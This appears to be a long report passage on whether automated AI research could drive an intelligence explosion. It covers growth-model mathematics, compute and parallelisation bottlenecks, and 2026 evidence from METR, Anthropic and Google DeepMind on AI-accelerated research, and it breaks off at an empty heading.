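Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the emphasis on research is a mistake. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. They also argue that research is hard to automate, judging that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. By the time AI can do everything a researcher does, they argue, it will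 be able to do most other jobs as well, and those jobs are worth far more in total. They expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI spreads through the whole economy.

Their productivity figures measure economic value, not AI capability. A software explosion could produce a far more capable model while adding almost nothing to national output in its first months. Software researchers can also do nearly all their work on a computer, whereas medical scientists have to handle tissue samples. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives further reasons to expect early automation of AI research: salaries are high, mistakes do little harm, regulation is light, and AI companies have records of their own work to train on. Events so far support this reply, at least for programming. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers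 at the leading AI companies had "largely stopped writing their own code".

Erdil and Barnett have a stronger point about experiments. If better ideas are of little use without more compute to test them, software progress will stall until someone builds more chips, and AI can speed up chip production only if it works throughout the chip industry and its suppliers. But this is an argument only against a software explosion. According to the reply, they leave out the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion is close to what they expect.

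Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, examine the physical side. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and they expect three stages:

- **AI directs human workers.** Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple each firm's, and former office workers might double the manual workforce. Together that is roughly a tenfold gain.
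- **Robots replace the workers.** Factories, machines and robots then copy themselves, about once a year at first.
- **Very small machines build almost anything.** Small things are faster to build, and fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days.

The one-year figure comes partly from American factories, which each year produce goods worth about half as much as their physical capital. At that rate the capital could copy itself in two years, and the authors expect AI management to shorten this to a year or less. They also calculate that a humanoid robot could pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000 and, working day and night, did $240,000 worth of work a year. But that price assumes the factories to build it already exist. Including the cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years.

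Binder gets a similar answer from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, the economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes few robots. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

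These estimates give a rough speed for the slowest part of a full-stack explosion. They also show that the chip production loop must include power stations as well as chip factories, since AI chips could not multiply far without new power stations. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and then supply it with energy and compute. Binder's calculation, however, assumes no self-improving AI and no new technology, so this kind of growth would not require an intelligence explosion first.

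The odds for a full-stack explosion don't account for regulation, which Binder also discusses. He thinks governments could slow an industrial explosion but would struggle to stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the countries that allowed it would soon be much richer. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. This argument is weaker for advanced chips than for steel or solar panels, because chipmakers depend on a few specialised suppliers. A country without access to ASML's machines would have to learn to make its own before it could automate their use.

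## Explosions sorted by the shape of growth

AI progress that feeds on itself might speed up for a few years and then settle at a faster constant pace. It might also keep speeding up indefinitely or, in theory, reach infinity on a particular date. Economists and AI forecasters usually study these possibilities with one short equation, and the result depends on a single exponent. The equation leaves out how long each round of improvement takes, which matters as much as the exponent.

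### One equation and its curves

Let A stand for some measure of AI, for now the efficiency of its software, and let dA/dt stand for the speed at which A is rising. The standard model makes that speed depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent p sets the shape of the curve. If p is 0, the speed doesn't depend on the level, and A rises in a straight line. If p is 1, the speed is proportional to the level and growth is exponential, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate.

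Doubling times show what other values of p do. When A is twice as high, it rises 2^p times as fast, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^p times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months:

| p | Shape of the curve | First three doublings, in months | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 12, 24, 48 | Percentage growth keeps falling |
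| 0.5 | Quadratic | 12, 17, 24 | Percentage growth keeps falling |
| 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12 | Percentage growth stays constant |
| 1.2 | Hyperbola | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | Vertical asymptote after 7.7 years |
| 2 | Hyperbola | 12, 6, 3 | Vertical asymptote after 2 years |

Growth is super-exponential if it eventually exceeds every exponential curve, which happens in this model whenever p is above 1. Each doubling then takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. With p = 2, that total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so A passes every level before month 24, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls growth that leads to one *singular*.

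Real data can follow a hyperbola for a time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which corresponds to p = 2. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, which shows that a hyperbola can fit the data for a very long time and still fail well before its asymptote.

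### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The other two symbols stand for two reasons research produces less than expected.

**Duplicated effort (λ).** Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles the pace of research, because some of them repeat each other's work. If λ is 0.6, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

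**β** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. Nobody can find the same idea twice, and people tend to find the easy ones early. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web. If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 24%.

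With a fixed human staff, p is 1 − β, which is 0.6 in this example, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population had grown, and the number of researchers with it.

AI changes the supply of researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, C. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much research labour, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

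dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Everything before the last term is constant, so this is the original equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is super-exponential if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 had already made the same substitution in their models of AI speeding up chip research.

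Both assumptions behind the substitution are open to question. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that assuming a fixed stock of chips is cautious, because a growing stock would supply more labour. But the model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic. Jones's equation is also only one of several theories of growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival theory, in which entrepreneurs who can no longer easily improve a product replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement.

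### Two meanings of r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, which this report calls p. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use it for the returns to research, which are the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation. Ho and Whitfill (2025) do the same in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

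The ratio comes from the condition for steady growth. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if growth in L raises it exactly as much as growth in A lowers it, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as L. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, so if research labour doubles once a year, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year.

The exponent 1 + λ − β and the ratio λ/β are both above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they differ away from that threshold. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last when r is the exponent, but about 95% as long when r is the ratio and β is 0.4.

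### A worked example

Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, and the first doubling under full automation takes 12 months. That doubling gives the company twice as much research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the rate by about 0.76. The net effect is a growth rate about 15% higher, so the next doubling takes 87% as long, or 10.4 months.

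The doubling times add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 92.7 months, so the asymptote is about 7.7 years after the start.

That date depends on more than the ratio λ/β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last and the asymptote is almost 15 years away.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A will become infinite. David Roodman, who fitted a similar model to the history of the world economy, wrote that an AI-driven explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". The asymptote is useful because it gives a date by which something missing from the model must limit growth. Forethought's midpoint estimate is that software can improve by another 12 orders of magnitude. In the worked example, even that much room would run out about 11 days before the asymptote. By then efficiency would be doubling every day and a half, which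 is hard to believe because training a leading model takes about three months.

### Faster than any exponential, with no asymptote

The equation dA/dt = k × A^p has a peculiarity: whenever growth is super-exponential, it is also singular. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A and is not true in general. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises forever but very slowly. The doubling times are roughly 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and the nth doubling takes about 12/n months. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, because the third and fourth doublings together take more than 6 months, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Growth therefore never reaches a vertical asymptote.

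Ord thinks the equation could describe AI research if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily slow this growth to below exponential.

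Growth without an asymptote can be faster than growth with one. Doubling times of 12, 6, 4, 3 … months produce more than 80 doublings in five years, while the worked example, which has an asymptote, produces seven. Being told that an explosion "won't be singular" is therefore not very reassuring by itself.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew the same distinction for economic output in 2019, in a passage that Cunningham quotes. In their "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. If we apply these definitions to AI efficiency, Ord's counterexample is Type I and the worked example is Type II.

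Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion to include only Type II, while their term "self-sustaining acceleration" covers both types. The two concepts are equivalent in Tadepalli's model, but only because it is built from power functions.

Observers would have trouble telling the types apart. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who assumed the standard equation would infer an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would be finite in every month, so growth would be Type I. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless observers already know the form of the equation. Such measurements are still evidence, and he would also consider how the strength of the feedback is changing and how far companies can shorten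 each round of improvement.

### Growth in steps

The equations so far describe smooth growth, in which every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next, but real feedback loops proceed in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. In AI research, a step can last months. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the *generation time*.

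When growth is super-exponential, it matters enormously whether it happens in steps or continuously. If each generation adds A² to A, starting from 1, the sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. It grows extremely fast, but every term is finite. The continuous version, dA/dt = A² with t measured in generations, also starts from 1 but reaches infinity after one generation, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

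Ord proves a general theorem about such loops. A has an asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The proof needs no algebra:

1. If the generation times have no finite total, the loop has gone round only a finite number of times by any given date. Each pass added a finite amount, so A is still finite.
2. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total.
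3. If both conditions hold, let D be the date by which all the passes are complete. Choose any level, however high. Some finite number of passes takes A beyond it, and those passes end before D. A therefore exceeds every level before D.

If generation times shrink too slowly, A never becomes infinite, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after 25 months, but it always stays finite. In another example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. After 25 months A is just over 3, and after a hundred years it is still only about 500, but within another year it reaches infinity. The theorem correctly classifies the second case as the explosive one, even though A grows far more slowly in it for the first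 hundred years.

Solomonoff's 1985 model shows how an asymptote could arise if each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work. When the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years. But the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute. Nobody can manufacture and install a new generation of chips in a minute, however fast the AI researchers think. The model also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, although progress in chips has required more and more researchers.

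### The worked example with a three-month minimum

If no generation can take less than three months, and each brings one doubling, the worked example starts as before. After ten doublings, at about five years and ten months, efficiency is 1,024 times its starting level and the next doubling takes exactly three months. Doublings cannot get any shorter after that, so growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. At 7.7 years, where the smooth curve goes vertical, efficiency is about 200,000 times its starting level.

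Another way to apply the minimum is to make every generation take three months from the start, and to calculate each generation's gain from its starting efficiency with the original equation. After seven and three-quarter years, efficiency is then roughly 9,000 times its initial level, which is lower than in the first version. However, the gain per generation keeps growing. By year ten, efficiency is hundreds of millions of times its initial level, and growth is still accelerating. This is a Type I explosion, whereas the first version is neither type because it stops accelerating.

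Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether better AI researchers improve each new generation by a larger proportion. Ord finds a constant proportion quite plausible, in which case he expects four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the generations, exponential growth at a much faster pace, and a slowdown as the room for improvement runs out. He also points out that an AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from such short loops to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Loops that involve training a model have a longer minimum length. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

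If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, progress cannot reach a vertical asymptote, but it could still be dangerously fast. Ord notes that AI that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, reaches a similar conclusion by questioning whether λ is constant. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's counterexample, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out improvements one after another. Experiments in AI research likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers must avoid repeating each other's work.

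Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI labour grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. Nobody has good measurements of how fast it improves. AI systems can share code and memories much more easily than people can, so the limit on how many can usefully work at once might start very high, but a supply of labour that keeps doubling would eventually reach any fixed limit.

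### Linked research sectors

A single exponent cannot describe research in several fields when advances in each help the others. Davidson and colleagues address this with their 2026 model of linked research sectors, which produced the simulated singularity within six years.

A small example shows how the links work. Let S be software efficiency and H the performance of chips, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^0.8 × H^0.3

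dH/dt = H^0.8 × S^0.3

On its own, each sector has an exponent of 0.8, so its percentage growth would keep falling. But if S and H start equal, they stay equal, and each grows with an exponent of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so progress accelerates in both. If better chips stopped helping software research, the loop would break. Software would slow down, and its help to chip research would not be enough to make chips accelerate.

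With more sectors, one writes all the exponents in a square table and calculates its dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the sectors reinforce one another overall. According to Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if this number is above 1, so it plays the same role as p in the simple equation. In the example it is 1.1. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

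The condition still describes smooth growth. It can show that linked sectors would accelerate, which is more believable than a singularity within six years. Ord's theorem applies to networks as well as single loops, so such a singularity would require passes around the network to become arbitrarily short.

### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these models, A is the efficiency of AI labour, so doubling A gives the company twice as many AI researchers who are no more intelligent than before. Ord observes that this models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

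It is a lower bound only if the AI can already do everything that research requires. Tadepalli objects that in models with a single stock of labour, quantity is a perfect substitute for quality. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI can do half of them, even unlimited AI labour raises total research output only about sixfold, given his assumption about how well progress on some tasks substitutes for progress on others. At 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed amount of AI labour is then spread over more tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra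 progress on one cannot compensate for too little on the other.

Modelling intelligence directly would require a scale, and researchers don't agree on one. They disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the ranks are. That decision affects the shape of growth, as chess ratings show. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

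Whether growth counts as super-exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. If A grows super-exponentially, its logarithm may grow only exponentially. But taking the logarithm does not remove an asymptote. If a quantity passes every level before some date, so does its logarithm, so growth that is singular on one scale is singular on the other at the same date.

The strength of the feedback doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability either. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% rise in capability raises research output by 0.3%. Research output then rises by 0.6%. On a scale that squares every capability score, the 2% becomes 4% and the 0.3% becomes 0.15%, but research output still rises by 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they use Epoch AI's index, so their estimate doesn't require the index to be the correct scale of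 intelligence.

However, whether growth has an asymptote can depend on the scale used to measure it. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while its percentage of correct answers reaches 100. Ord thinks that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, would also go to infinity. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but the system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at work whose quality no computer can check.

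## Whether software research alone can keep accelerating

A software explosion would have to run on existing chips, with AI doing the research. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. AI systems can do all the work of AI research.
2. The returns to research are above one, so doubling the research input more than doubles the efficiency of AI software.
3. A fixed stock of chips provides enough computing power to run experiments and train new models.
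4. Millions of copies of an AI system can usefully divide the work.
5. AI software is far from its limits.

If all five are true, each improvement brings the next one sooner until the room for improvement runs out. If one is false, AI may still speed up research a great deal before the speedup levels off.

### Whether AI can do all of the research

AI's share of the work is rising quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), cites figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on its own research and development. Claude led more than 26% of that work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of decisions about how to proceed with AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released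 in 2025.

AI that leads a quarter of the work is still far from doing all of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested such contributions could come soon.

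In July 2026 METR published a more direct test of what AI can do alone. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Over two years, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR first estimated how much human labour these improvements took. Two of the most prolific contributors estimated that six of their entries, which together cut training time by 9.8%, took about 140 hours. An AI model also estimated the hours behind every entry. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

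Six AI models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have cut it by about 4%. Opus 4.8 was better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 only up to about $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the two best models' gains came from changes worth accepting.

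The break-even budgets depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the budget would rise to $14,400. The AI models also spent most of their money on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR didn't test people and AI working together, which is how laboratories mostly use AI, and stronger models have come out since. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace the contest's human contributors, but weak evidence about the models of 2027.

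Patel expects the gap to close soon because AI has improved so quickly at mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. He quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, and replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does, since a laboratory mainly wants a training recipe that works and can do without a theory of why it works.

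The comparison is helpful, but checking a result is often much harder in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, whereas testing a new training method may require a large run that costs millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with designing the network itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

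### How researchers estimate the returns

The usual method for estimating the returns to software research compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research input. If the efficiency of some kind of software doubled three times while research input doubled twice, the returns were 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The method works only if efficiency has grown at a fairly steady pace.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled each year. They estimate that research staff and the chips for experiments have each roughly tripled each year as well, which puts the returns at about 1, the threshold. Small changes to these figures would move the returns above or below it. Their listed estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main phase of training in small runs, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. If research input triples each year,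 these two rates imply returns of 0.4 and 2.1.

The figures for research input are not much better. Companies' headcounts include many people who do no research, and outsiders don't know how a lab divides its research budget between staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research input, then input has recently grown much faster than threefold, and the returns are lower than they look.

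Epoch AI's estimates of returns to research for several kinds of software range from about 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for AI is 1.2, but they consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Both ranges run from below one to well above it, so the historical record doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper illustrates this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken more and more research effort. But estimates of the returns to research already include this effect, and progress still accelerates if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's observation does show that the extra labour is necessary, and that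 an explosion would stall if it stopped helping.

The NanoGPT contest is a small piece of evidence on the other side. As the training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half, the human effort behind each 1% gain hardly changed, so ideas didn't get noticeably harder to find over that doubling of speed. METR's researchers doubt that this would hold over a wider range, and their estimates of effort are rough.

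### Whether chips would hold the research back

The historical estimates come from years in which companies added chips about as fast as they added people. In a software explosion, only the labour would grow. How much that matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Suppose a laboratory's supply of research labour grows 100-fold while its computing power for experiments stays the same, and that the two were equally important at the start. Standard production formulas from economics give very different results:

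| How labour and experiments combine | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| Labour can fully replace experiments | About 50-fold |
| Output depends on the square root of labour times experiments | 10-fold |
| Labour is a poor replacement (elasticity of substitution of 0.5) | Almost 2-fold, and never more than 2-fold |
| Every unit of labour needs its own experiments | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closest to the truth by looking at how AI companies' use of labour and compute changed with the relative price of the two. One version of their analysis suggested that labour replaces compute quite easily. Another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, suggested that labour hardly replaces compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill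 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

AI companies behave as if experiments matter. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. But more efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments, and more intelligent researchers may choose better ones. The two NanoGPT contributors each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips for all their entries, and one of them thought that ideas were the bottleneck. However, a NanoGPT run takes two minutes on eight chips, so the contest is weak evidence about methods that have to be tested on thousands.

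A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the final training run. Many past innovations have saved more in large runs than in small ones, so their benefit may depend on runs continuing to grow. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 40,000. In such a world, even excellent software research would achieve little until someone built more chips. The paper also suggests that the historical pattern may not reflect such a limit. Researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they knew larger runs were coming, and might have found different ones if the number of chips had been fixed.

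Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the data and assumptions behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues describe possible experiments. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more people and others more compute, then compare their progress. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less. Asking managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. Such a survey would collect only opinions, but those managers have seen more of the relevant evidence than anyone outside the company.

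### Whether millions of copies can divide the work

A huge AI workforce would face the two obstacles that Trammell describes: some computations must wait for earlier ones, and the workers must avoid repeating one another's work. Faster chips could shorten the wait, but a software explosion would have to happen without them.

Copies of one model are particularly likely to repeat each other's work because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects this problem to shrink because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and future teams of AI systems could be more varied than human ones.

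Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past research more than the difficulty of coordinating them did. We therefore can't infer from historical returns what would happen once researchers were abundant. Returns below one would still be evidence against an explosion on fixed inputs, but returns above one would no longer be enough to predict it.

The objection applies to adding researchers, but AI could also make each researcher faster or more intelligent. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with nine others. However, that researcher still has to wait for training runs, and would spend a larger share of their time waiting.

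Trammell also proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, and a fixed amount of time. They would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then test whether better coordination tools change that size. The time limit would help distinguish effort wasted by working in parallel from the difficulty of finding new ideas once the easy ones are gone.

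### Whether software is far from its limits

Forethought's midpoint estimate is that software could still improve by 12 orders of magnitude, so a physical limit is unlikely to be the first thing that stops an intelligence explosion. Progress so far shows no obvious limit either. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026.

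Some parts of the process can reach their limits much sooner. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed. Training data could also run short. Developers may be able to gain from better filtering of existing text only once, although AI systems could help create new tasks for the later phases of training.

### What has happened inside the laboratories

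The best public evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data that included benchmark scores, headcount and training compute. They found that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

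The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index mostly covers well-defined tasks, and recent models score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of it are largely secret. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

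Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Human researchers developed these models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period includes most of that change, so reasoning models alone probably don't explain the new doubling. But another such invention could have contributed, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish its effect from that of AI labour.

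If AI really did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each normally grows fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold.
2. Doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 16 × 16 = 256-fold. Training compute still supplies only a factor of 4, so better methods must supply 64.
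3. Since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4, methods must improve three times as fast as before.
4. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour.

Cotra allows for methods improving only twice as fast, because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI. This gives a range of four to nine. She raises the estimate to about ten because the faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff give a figure of about twelve. Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this however many people it hired.

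A tenfold speed-up may still be too small for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity gained 9% per index point, against the 15% needed. They assumed a fourfold rise over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and considered even that too generous. On Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour with the same experiments gives only about 3.2 times the research output, or about 7% per point over 16 points. But if nearly all of that rise came in the last eight points, the gain would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. The loop could therefore have recently become strong enough even if the two-year average is too low.

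The acceleration at Anthropic also happened while the company was adding chips, so it shows that AI labour can help when compute is growing, but doesn't test whether a software explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips. Lorica notes that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration in the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for various bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

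Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress, which is met when the company observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

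Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes a report from October in which Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

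The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict if "major factor" means that progress sped up. Both could be true if AI did much of the work but new ideas were getting harder to find, so the pace stayed the same. Google DeepMind may also have used AI less effectively than Anthropic, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things.

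### What forecasters expect

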